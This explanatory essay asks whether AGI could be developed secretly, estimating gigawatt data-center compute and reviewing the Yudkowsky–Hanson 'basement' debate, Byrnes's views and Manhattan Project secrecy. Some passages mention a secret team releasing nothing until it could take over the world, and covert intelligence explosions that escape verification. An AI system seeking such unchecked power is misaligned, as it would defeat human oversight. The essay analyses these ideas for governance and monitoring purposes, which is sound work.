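# Secret AGI projects and the visibility of gigawatt AI data centers

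## What a gigawatt AI data center is and what it can train

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems. The largest now draw about a gigawatt (a billion watts) of electricity, which the research group Epoch AI estimates is enough for around a million American homes (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). Companies spend tens of billions of dollars on such sites because more computation has so far produced more capable models. Some of these companies, including OpenAI, are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Whether anyone could build AGI in secret now depends in part on these buildings, which are hard to hide, and on how much outsiders can infer from them about the work inside.

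### Training and running a model

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A computer feeds the network a piece of data, compares its output with the output the developers want, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In the first stage, pretraining, the network trains on a large and varied body of text and other material. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successes. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the developer can run the model to answer questions or do work, which is called inference.

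Compute, the computing power that goes into AI, is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The speed of a chip or data center is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), while the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

Many of the chips are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPUs and Trainium. Some chips are several times faster than others, depending on make and year, so analysts convert them into a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets this at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the H100's top speed on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that takes up little memory. As far as Epoch knows, most training runs for frontier models, the most capable of their time, use this format.

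IT power is the most electricity a data center's computers can draw, and facility power is the most the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. To estimate facility power, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and by 1.4 for other operators. Both terms refer to capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

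### From a gigawatt to a training run

How much computation can a gigawatt of IT power support? Suppose that the site holds nothing but the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a machine the size of a large cabinet that links 72 of them. Each chip draws up to 1,200 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from a firm that studies the chip industry. The chip is only part of the load, however. The server around it also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking, which multiply the draw by 1.53. Switches between servers and the machines that manage them multiply it by a further 1.14. Epoch AI takes both factors from Nvidia's published designs, and their product is 1.74. So:

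1,000,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 480,000 chips

That works out to 2.09 kilowatts per chip. SemiAnalysis's all-in figure is lower, at 1.87 kilowatts, even though it includes a share of the cooling. At 1.87 kilowatts per chip, the site would hold about 535,000 chips, so the estimate of 480,000 may be a little low.

The next step is speed. Nvidia lists 720 petaFLOP/s of 8-bit performance for the whole 72-chip machine, or 10 petaFLOP/s per chip (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP). This number assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the nominal rate by skipping zeros in the calculation. Frontier training runs mostly do without it, so the number to use is half as large, 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and SemiAnalysis gives the same value. One such chip therefore equals about 2.5 H100s:

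480,000 chips × 5 × 10^15 ÷ 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents

The choice of chip matters more than it may seem to. Nvidia's newer GB300 chip draws 1,400 watts, as listed in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, but is no faster on 8-bit numbers. A gigawatt would power only about 410,000 of them, or 1.04 million H100-equivalents. (The newer chip's advantages are its memory and its speed on even coarser 4-bit numbers.)

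The last step, turning the rate into a total, requires two more assumptions. The first is that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. This is in line with practice, since OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, as Lee (2025) notes in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. The second is a utilization of 40%, meaning that the chips average 40% of their top speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

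480,000 chips × 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8,640,000 s ≈ 8 × 10^27 FLOP

Forty percent is somewhat generous. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15–35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies, though on a chip with slower connections than the H100. That range would lower the total to 3–7 × 10^27 FLOP. Reinforcement learning uses the chips even less efficiently. The total is therefore fairly reliable only as an order of magnitude.

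Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. The site then had about 370,000 H100-equivalents. At the same rate per H100-equivalent, a gigawatt of Blackwell chips could complete roughly 75 a month.

These figures assume a gigawatt of IT power, but a reported "gigawatt" may refer to facility power instead. At Epoch's ratio of 1.4 between facility and IT power, only about 41% of a facility's electricity reaches the GPUs themselves, and the same calculation gives about 340,000 chips per gigawatt of facility power instead of 480,000.

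### The largest sites and their cost

Epoch AI's November update, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest operating AI data center. Amazon owns the site, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it. Epoch estimates that it is the only site so far with more than a gigawatt of IT power. In September 2026, Epoch still ranked Colossus 2 first, at 946 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, and belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI.

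| Site | Hardware owner | Known users | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Epoch estimates these numbers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. The last two columns give 1.24 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt for Abilene and 1.18 million for Colossus 2, close to the 1.2 million calculated above. This is only a rough check, and not an independent one, because Epoch uses much the same formula. New Carlisle, which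 uses Amazon's own chips, has only 0.79 million per gigawatt, so it ranks third in compute despite having the most power of any site.

Epoch AI finds that the largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and that the record for compute at a single site has since doubled every seven months. By its count, the record for IT power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028 if the company completes it as planned.

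Epoch estimates a capital cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is typically lower, at about $30 billion, because a smaller share of that power goes to expensive chips. At these rates, New Carlisle would cost about $39 billion, but Epoch applies the same cost per watt to every site regardless of hardware, and actual prices vary widely.

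### Site, chips, run and model

People who discuss secret AI projects can easily confuse a data center with a training run, or a training run with a model, so it helps to distinguish four things.

The site is the land, the buildings, the cooling equipment and the electrical supply. Epoch counts buildings as one site if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 kilometers) and share a hardware owner or an operator, even if they are not on the same network.

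A data center's chips arrive in stages, and the company that uses them may not own them. The Abilene site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, 510,000 in May and a million by November. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from cloud companies.

A training run is a single computation that uses some of a site's chips for weeks or months, so a site can host several at once. On April 8, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was training seven models in parallel, as the blogger alby13 (2026) reported in *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models*. They ranged from an image and video generator to a language model with ten trillion parameters. A run also costs much less than building the site. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 chip costs a large cloud company about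 $1.86 an hour to own and operate. At that rate, using the whole gigawatt site for 100 days costs about $2.1 billion, compared with the $38 billion it took to build.

Training a frontier model may take a hundred thousand chips, but the result is a file that far fewer chips can run. A model with ten trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up ten terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. A single GB200 cabinet has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory on its 72 chips, enough to load and run such a model.

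The best recent example of how much of a large site one training run uses is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's research vice president Aidan Clark told reporters that the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data center in Texas for pretraining, its largest run to date, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said the GPUs were Blackwell chips, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang also said the launch marked the arrival of AGI, which TechSpot treated mainly as a sales pitch.

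A hundred thousand Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s and need about 210 megawatts of IT power. According to Epoch's timeline, Abilene was the only Stargate site in Texas with AI chips in operation by then. Depending on when the run took place, it used between about a quarter of the site, as it stood in November 2026, and nearly all of it, as it stood in the first three months of that year. Both shares are minimums because Clark said "more than" 100,000 chips. If the run lasted 100 days at 40% utilization, it used about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, a fifth of what a full gigawatt could provide in the same time.

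Across a whole company the share is smaller. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax in slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Epoch estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference for its users. If final runs still took a tenth of the research and development half that year, they used around 5% of the company's compute. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

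From above, the roof of a data center hall looks the same whether the chips inside are training the next frontier model, testing small ideas for it, or answering customers' questions.

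## Early forecasts that a small team would build AGI unnoticed

The idea that a small group might build AGI before anyone noticed developed in the 2000s, mainly in the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Yudkowsky built on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, but Good had expected a huge and expensive machine.

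### From a costly machine to a basement

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

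Good also thought that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron. Even before adjusting for inflation, that is more than twice the estimated price of a gigawatt site today. He doubted that anyone would raise more than about £100 million. He expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural network, learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and handle ordinary language with ease. Apart from the date, his forecast describes current frontier models fairly well, including their high cost. He also expected signs that the machine was coming. Many people would have "talked big" and others "built small" before a design existed, and by about 1980, impressive joint work by people and computers would bring in large grants.

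Yudkowsky also expected an intelligence explosion, but he didn't think it would require an expensive project. He debated the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University in a series of blog posts in late 2008, and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. "Foom" was their word for a sudden jump in one AI's ability, which Yudkowsky expected to take weeks or hours rather than years.

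At Jane Street he described the scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement." In this scenario, a programming team much like the small AGI projects of the time combines some deep new insights with published work. It works in its basement for a while and emerges with an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He saw "very strong reason" to believe that the explosion would be local in this way. He was much less sure of the timing and would not name even a decade. In a 2013 report he acknowledged that a large agency with huge amounts of hardware might get there first, though he expected algorithms to matter more.

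Yudkowsky's main evidence was biological. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of which he took to be junk, so he concluded that the brain's design must be fairly simple, simpler than Windows Vista. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have added much complicated machinery, yet only humans do science. A small difference in design therefore seemed to make an enormous difference in ability. He guessed that about ten discoveries were still missing, each the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality, and admitted that this was more an intuition than a calculation. He had estimated in 2008 that a desktop computer of that year could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that perhaps one from 1996 could too.

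### Why secrecy would follow

Put as premises, the case comes to this:

- What is missing is insight. A handful of ideas separates existing programs from AGI, and a few good researchers could find them.
- The hardware is cheap. Once someone has the ideas, ordinary computers are enough.
- Self-improvement is fast and local. The program goes from unimpressive to superintelligent (far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field) within weeks or less, and the gains stay with the team that built it.

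Each premise removes something that outsiders could notice. If a few people are enough, the project needs no hiring drive and few people could leak it. If ordinary computers are enough, the team doesn't have to buy unusual equipment or construct a building. If the jump to superintelligence takes weeks, no products or partial successes appear in the preceding years to alert rivals or governments. The conclusion needs all three premises, because even a small team with a quick route to superintelligence would be visible if it needed a gigawatt of power.

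Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. When someone asked whether the team in the basement would release nothing until it could take over the world, he agreed and added, to laughter, that the basement would have no windows. The secrecy policy was serious, though. Another questioner asked about government secrecy. Yudkowsky was not very afraid of it, because governments had people and computers, and he did not think anyone could solve the problem just by using more of either.

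Carl Shulman, also at the Singularity Institute, considered what cheap hardware would mean for treaties. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) asked how far the history of nuclear weapons is a guide to software with human-level intelligence. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that inspectors can look for the rare materials and large specialized equipment that nuclear weapons require, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Verifying an agreement would therefore take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of such people and computers throughout a country's territory. A country that cheated and set off a covert intelligence explosion might also be too strong for sanctions by the time anyone found out.

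However, the secret project they had in mind was a government "AI Manhattan Project", launched to gain a few months or years over rivals, rather than the work of a small team. Most of what they wrote depended on how much an intelligence explosion would speed up progress. They also thought that early AI systems might eventually make verification easier. A commenter on their summary asked whether a race between corporations also deserved consideration.

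In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was more cautious about how large the project would be. He argued that whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, would need so many kinds of expertise and equipment that only a large project could manage it, and that such a project would be comparatively easy to watch. He thought AI might take a very large research program, or a small group might put the last piece in place, and he did not rule out a lone programmer. A small project was more likely if the design depended on a few basic principles and most earlier work was public. Theoretical work done with pencil and paper would be hard to monitor, but he noted that serious AI researchers usually leave a trail of papers, talks and contacts. A team that meant to hide from the start could pose as an ordinary software business.

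### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson gave the basement scenario "a small chance" and thought it worth some people's time, but he objected that innovation does not normally work this way. His 2008 example was Douglas Engelbart, who had proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools, use those to build better tools, and so on. Engelbart understood the potential of computers long before most people, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not become dramatically more productive, even at making tools, before it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson thought a few more key insights would not have saved it, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

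He applied the same reasoning to minds, arguing that a mind is powerful mainly because of the knowledge, routines and strategies it contains, and less because of its architecture. He compared it to New York. Someone could lay out a better-designed city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York is valuable for everything already in it. A program in a basement would stay far behind unless it could inherit what people already know.

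Hanson also thought that a team that sealed itself off would stop learning other companies' secrets. Software companies in Silicon Valley accept that departing employees will take some secrets with them, because they learn other companies' secrets in the same way. He made an exception for total war and for technology with a direct military use, where it could be wise for one side to keep a discovery to itself. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no firms that traded their private research only with one another. He said research was either published, in which case the basement team could read it too, or proprietary.

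### How the forecasts have fared

The premise that cheap hardware would be enough has held up worst. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to pretrain GPT-6 Astra, and no developer has reached the frontier with anything like a desktop computer, so the premise is refuted as a forecast of how powerful AI would first arrive. Yudkowsky's desktop estimate survives in a weaker sense, because it concerned what a well-designed mind would need, and the amount of compute present designs use cannot settle that. In 2021 he attributed the heavy use of compute to researchers' limitations rather than to any basic fact about computer science. He may be right, but it is hard to see how anyone could test this without building the better design. He was closer on the hardware needed to run a finished system, since one cabinet of chips can hold a model that took a large data center to train, though a basement team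 would still have to obtain the model.

The evidence on how many insights AI requires is more mixed. Nearly all frontier models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that takes only a few pages to describe. This seems closer to the handful of ideas Yudkowsky expected than to a mind assembled from thousands of specialized parts. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued for in his debate with Hanson, and that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity it took. He concluded that the outcome was even further from Hanson's view than his own view had been.

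That is fair for architecture, but the simple design could not have worked without the "warm computers" he had dismissed in 2011. Even the search for new ideas now takes a lot of hardware, since developers use much of their research compute for experiments. So insight has been a bottleneck, but companies have mostly needed chips to get it.

Fast, local self-improvement has not happened yet. AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that develop it, so some of the feedback that Good described exists. But it is happening at firms that have very large data centers and had already spent years selling steadily better models. Yudkowsky granted in 2021 that scaling alone might bring AI to human level or somewhat beyond, without the recursive self-improvement he had once thought necessary, and that AI might stay at that level for a while. None of this rules out a sudden jump later.

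Hanson has been more accurate on the points that bear most on secrecy. Several companies are close to the frontier, methods spread between them, and their models depend on the knowledge in an enormous body of human writing. But he was badly wrong about how a machine would acquire that knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered facts about the world into a database by hand, and he accepted Lenat's view that AI learned slowly because it knew so little. Instead, a fairly simple network learned this knowledge directly from text. Hanson also thought brain emulations were slightly more likely to come before hand-built AI than after it, and emulations still look distant.

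After his 2011 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. This was the closest either of them came to predicting scaling. Hanson did not foresee that one general method would keep improving across most kinds of intellectual work as companies gave it more chips and data. He had also imagined progress shared across a whole economy, but the most advanced AI is built by a few companies that can pay for sites costing tens of billions of dollars.

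### Byrnes's defense of the basement

All of this evidence comes from one family of methods, so someone who expects a different method to produce AGI can accept it and still expect a small team to succeed unnoticed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, holds this view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind today's AI products, will never reach superintelligence, but that a more brain-like algorithm will. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead assume that LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

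Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated in about a hundred million similar units, that starts out random and learns from experience. Its design has to fit in the genome along with everything else. Humans used the same unmodified design to invent farming, science and rockets, though it had not evolved for any of them. He concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists, which nobody understands and people are trying to find.

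From there he reaches conclusions close to the old premises. He estimates that AGI that thinks at human speed would need roughly one consumer gaming GPU for both training and running, and a thousand times less training compute than the LLMs of 2022. Once the new method did anything that looked like a step toward AGI, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0–30 person-years of work and at most about two calendar years. The developers might never release an early version, because they would not need the revenue and their time would be better spent improving the system. Unlike Yudkowsky, he reaches these conclusions without assuming that the AI rewrites itself.

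His compute estimate implies a very small project. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Byrnes expects that researchers would in practice use something like ten H100 chips. At the 40% utilization assumed in the earlier calculation for a gigawatt site, the run would take:

2 × 10^22 FLOP ÷ (10 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Byrnes himself says a couple of weeks. Ten H100s are equivalent to four GB200 chips, which need about eight kilowatts with their share of the surrounding equipment, roughly what a home charger for an electric car draws. The gigawatt site could complete about 400,000 such runs in 100 days. No permit or satellite image would reveal a project this small, and Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could run one once the method was known. He therefore thinks that knowing where all the giant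 data centers are would help governments only marginally.

He presents the compute figure as a guess, which he defends elsewhere, and writes that he could be wrong about LLMs. He says the new method is "probably" 5 to 25 years away, but adds that nobody knows. That means about 2030 to 2050, so it is no evidence against him that no such project has surfaced by the end of 2026. In a note added in July 2026, he kept his position. He argued that the long run of efficiency gains in LLMs comes from their dependence on data and compute, so it does not show that a brain-like method would need a similar run.

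Other parts of the essay are now less convincing. Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem then unsolved, to explain how a simple answer could escape so many clever people. He thought it might have an elegant proof. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. The comparison still makes sense, but Byrnes's expectation that LLMs would remain an everyday research aid, like Google or a programming tool, is now hard to defend. If LLMs can do original research, they may find the new algorithm themselves, most likely inside a company with a great many chips. Byrnes anticipated this objection and replied that he was not sure he cared, because his concern was with what happens after the discovery.

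### Whether a large cluster would get there first

The commenter who wrote the longest reply under the essay accepts that a much better algorithm may exist but disputes that it would arrive complete. Inefficient early versions might need a thousand times more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match a top expert. Whoever had a large cluster could make such a version work while everyone else was still refining it. The commenter therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a far bigger machine to train a system that automates much of AI research. This is the strongest objection to the basement scenario among the replies, because the commenter accepts Byrnes's premise about the brain and still expects the breakthrough to happen in a large data center.

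Developers could also combine the new algorithm with existing methods. Byrnes expects a slow climb to human level because a brain-like system would not learn by imitating text as LLMs do. The commenter sees no reason it couldn't learn partly by imitation, and suggests using 10^26 FLOP to train it to imitate the best available data, which would make weaker versions useful sooner. Doing that much computation in 100 days would take about 5,800 GB200 chips drawing about 12 megawatts, far too much for a basement but a small fraction of what the largest sites use.

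Byrnes and the commenter also disagree about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Byrnes recalls that getting it to the level of a skilled human was hard and that going far beyond took little more effort. The commenter estimates that the second step takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Someone who began with ten H100s would then need 300 to 3,000, which would slow the project down without making it very visible. The commenter's better point is that a simple idea can take years to work out. The commenter writes that a guide of about 30 pages could convey the core of how LLMs work, yet developing them took many years of research.

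Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some specific obstacle were slow to remove, and he cannot think of one. He argues that once researchers understood the brain's method in outline, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details. He concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but offers four counterexamples: Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Only the chain reaction approaches the scale of what he predicts, and turning it into a weapon took one of the largest projects in history.

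## The Manhattan Project and later secret state programs as precedents

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of a government keeping a very large project secret. It cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War, and employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) takes the employment figure from a once-secret personnel report and estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, or one American in every 250. The total was much higher than the peak because workers came and went constantly. At the Hanford construction site in Washington state, a fifth of the workers left in an average month. Most Americans learned about the project on August 6, 1945, when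 President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

A government can hide a project's existence, purpose, progress, or results. It can hide the purpose even when people can see the site. With the Manhattan Project, the United States mostly hid the purpose and the progress. The project's factories and towns were too big to hide from the people who lived nearby.

### How the United States kept the bomb secret

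General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, divided the work into compartments. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs and could discuss them only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb, the laboratory's director J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly talks across compartments because the scientists could not solve difficult problems without them. But Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most. Nearly everyone else built or ran factories, and few of them could have revealed the project's purpose because few knew it.

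Congress was a bigger problem, because it had to approve the funding. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the bomb would cost $400 million. Bush wrote that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the request before an appropriations committee, as Wellerstein (2011) recounts in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*. At first officials used money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 that was no longer enough, and they put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". The reporter Catie Edmondson said in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. She read the floor debates and found no one who had asked about it. One of the members told a journalist, but the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn,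 took the journalist aside and said a good American would not write about it, and the journalist did not.

Some members of Congress noticed the spending anyway. Truman, then a senator, led a committee on waste in the war effort. It decided to visit Hanford, but the War Department refused. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan who inspected military sites at his own expense, became suspicious about Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, because nobody would let him in or tell him why. Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) wrote of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the project's size and cost. Engel finally visited Oak Ridge that year, after the White House approved the trip. It is unclear how much longer officials could have put Congress off if the war had continued.

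The government also relied on newspapers to cooperate voluntarily, without the threat of fines. The Office of Censorship sent editors lists of subjects to avoid, and a 1943 request covered atomic energy and uranium. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story about a "mystery city" at Los Alamos by John Raper, a columnist just back from a vacation in New Mexico. Raper named Oppenheimer as its head, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, and reported rumors of tremendous explosions and a theory that Oppenheimer was working on a beam to stop the engines of German planes. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, considers this the most damaging press leak of the war because it could give a spy the site's location, its rough size and the name of a theoretical physicist. Groves thought about having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was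 in his sixties. He also had the Office of Censorship stop a follow-up in *Time*.

This was one of many leaks. The project's official history counts more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorized disclosures (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, 2014). Most of the disclosures were careless remarks (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *Media Censorship*), and some were made in church sermons (Gizmodo, *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II*).

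The main sites were in thinly populated places, where the army built towns for the workers. At Oak Ridge, officials told farming families in the fall of 1942 that they had to leave, in some cases by nailing a notice to a fence post, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia. The town that replaced the farms grew to more than 75,000 people. The sites were visible to people nearby. The head of the boys' school that had stood at Los Alamos told the army that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some sort of scientific project there, but had lost interest after several months of learning nothing more.

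The director of the Office of Censorship later called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war". Wellerstein disagrees. He thinks the army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, and that Groves needed luck as well as good security.

### Whether Oak Ridge used a seventh of the country's electricity

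Using wartime records, the physicist Cameron Reed found in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* that Oak Ridge used about 1% of American electricity. Kenneth Nichols, the officer who ran the Manhattan Engineer District, put the share at one-seventh in his 1987 autobiography, which is about 16 times too high. The National Park Service still repeats his figure on its *Oak Ridge Wayside* sign. If Oak Ridge had used that much, it would be remarkable that nobody worked out what was going on.

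Oak Ridge's consumption peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month, an average of 269 megawatts. The whole country generated about 22,700 million kilowatt-hours in a typical month between 1943 and 1945. So:

200 million kWh ÷ 22,700 million kWh ≈ 0.9%

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplied the site. The utility had a capacity of 2,507 megawatts at the end of the war, and Oak Ridge's transmission lines could carry 310 megawatts, or about an eighth of that. This is close enough to a seventh to make Reed's explanation plausible.

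Oak Ridge was still a very large customer of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and anyone who could see the utility's records would have noticed it. But wartime factories across the region were using a lot of power, and a foreign analyst would have needed a reason to look at Oak Ridge in particular. The largest AI data center now operating, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has nearly four times as much IT power as Oak Ridge used at its wartime peak.

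### Who found out

Germany seems to have learned very little about the Manhattan Project, and there is no sign that the Axis powers followed up Raper's article. After Germany surrendered, the Allies held leading German physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones. When the radio reported Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it was an atomic bomb. Another physicist later expressed surprise that they had known nothing about the American preparations. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) warns against reading too much into the transcripts, because a man's questions or silence on one evening don't establish what he knew.

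The Soviet Union, then an ally, learned a great deal about the bomb project through spies. In July 1941 a British committee known as MAUD concluded that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. The spy John Cairncross passed its report to Soviet intelligence, and it reached Moscow by October, the same month that Bush briefed Roosevelt on it. The historian David Holloway describes what followed in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, used the same design. Soviet agents also reported that a test would take place on July 10, 1945, with a yield of 5 kilotons, though it took place six days later and was about four times as powerful.

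American security officers did not realize any of this. Their 1944 internal history concluded that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out, according to Secrecy News' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). Compartmentalization was effective against construction workers and columnists, but much less so against Fuchs, whose job gave him a legitimate reason to know how the bomb worked.

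Censorship of nuclear research alerted a Soviet physicist to the Western bomb effort without any help from spies. In 1939 a group of physicists in the United States had tried to get their colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and papers continued to appear for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, as Smyth recounts in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of the project. The committee succeeded, and early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and that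 their governments had classified the research. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* suggests that he was well placed to notice because he had helped discover spontaneous fission.

His inference was correct, but it probably mattered less than the story suggests. The MAUD report had reached Moscow six months before he wrote. Holloway traces Stalin's September 1942 order to start a small research project to intelligence about German work on the bomb and to a directive drafted by the physicist Abram Ioffe.

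The Soviet government also did not act quickly once it had the secret. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the British material was a trap, and the German army was advancing on Moscow. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project still had only about a thousand people in early 1945. Stalin made it the country's top priority two weeks after Hiroshima, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. He had known about the Manhattan Project for years, but proof that a bomb worked changed his mind.

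### Measuring a plant by its power supply

After 1945, the United States had to find out about a secret Soviet program. The Soviet government built ten closed nuclear cities, many of them deep in the forests of the Urals and Siberia, and left them off its maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, a history in the CIA's journal. American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb varied widely. The United States discovered the first test through a long-range nuclear detection system it had just set up, and without that system the test might have stayed secret, Holloway argues in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*.

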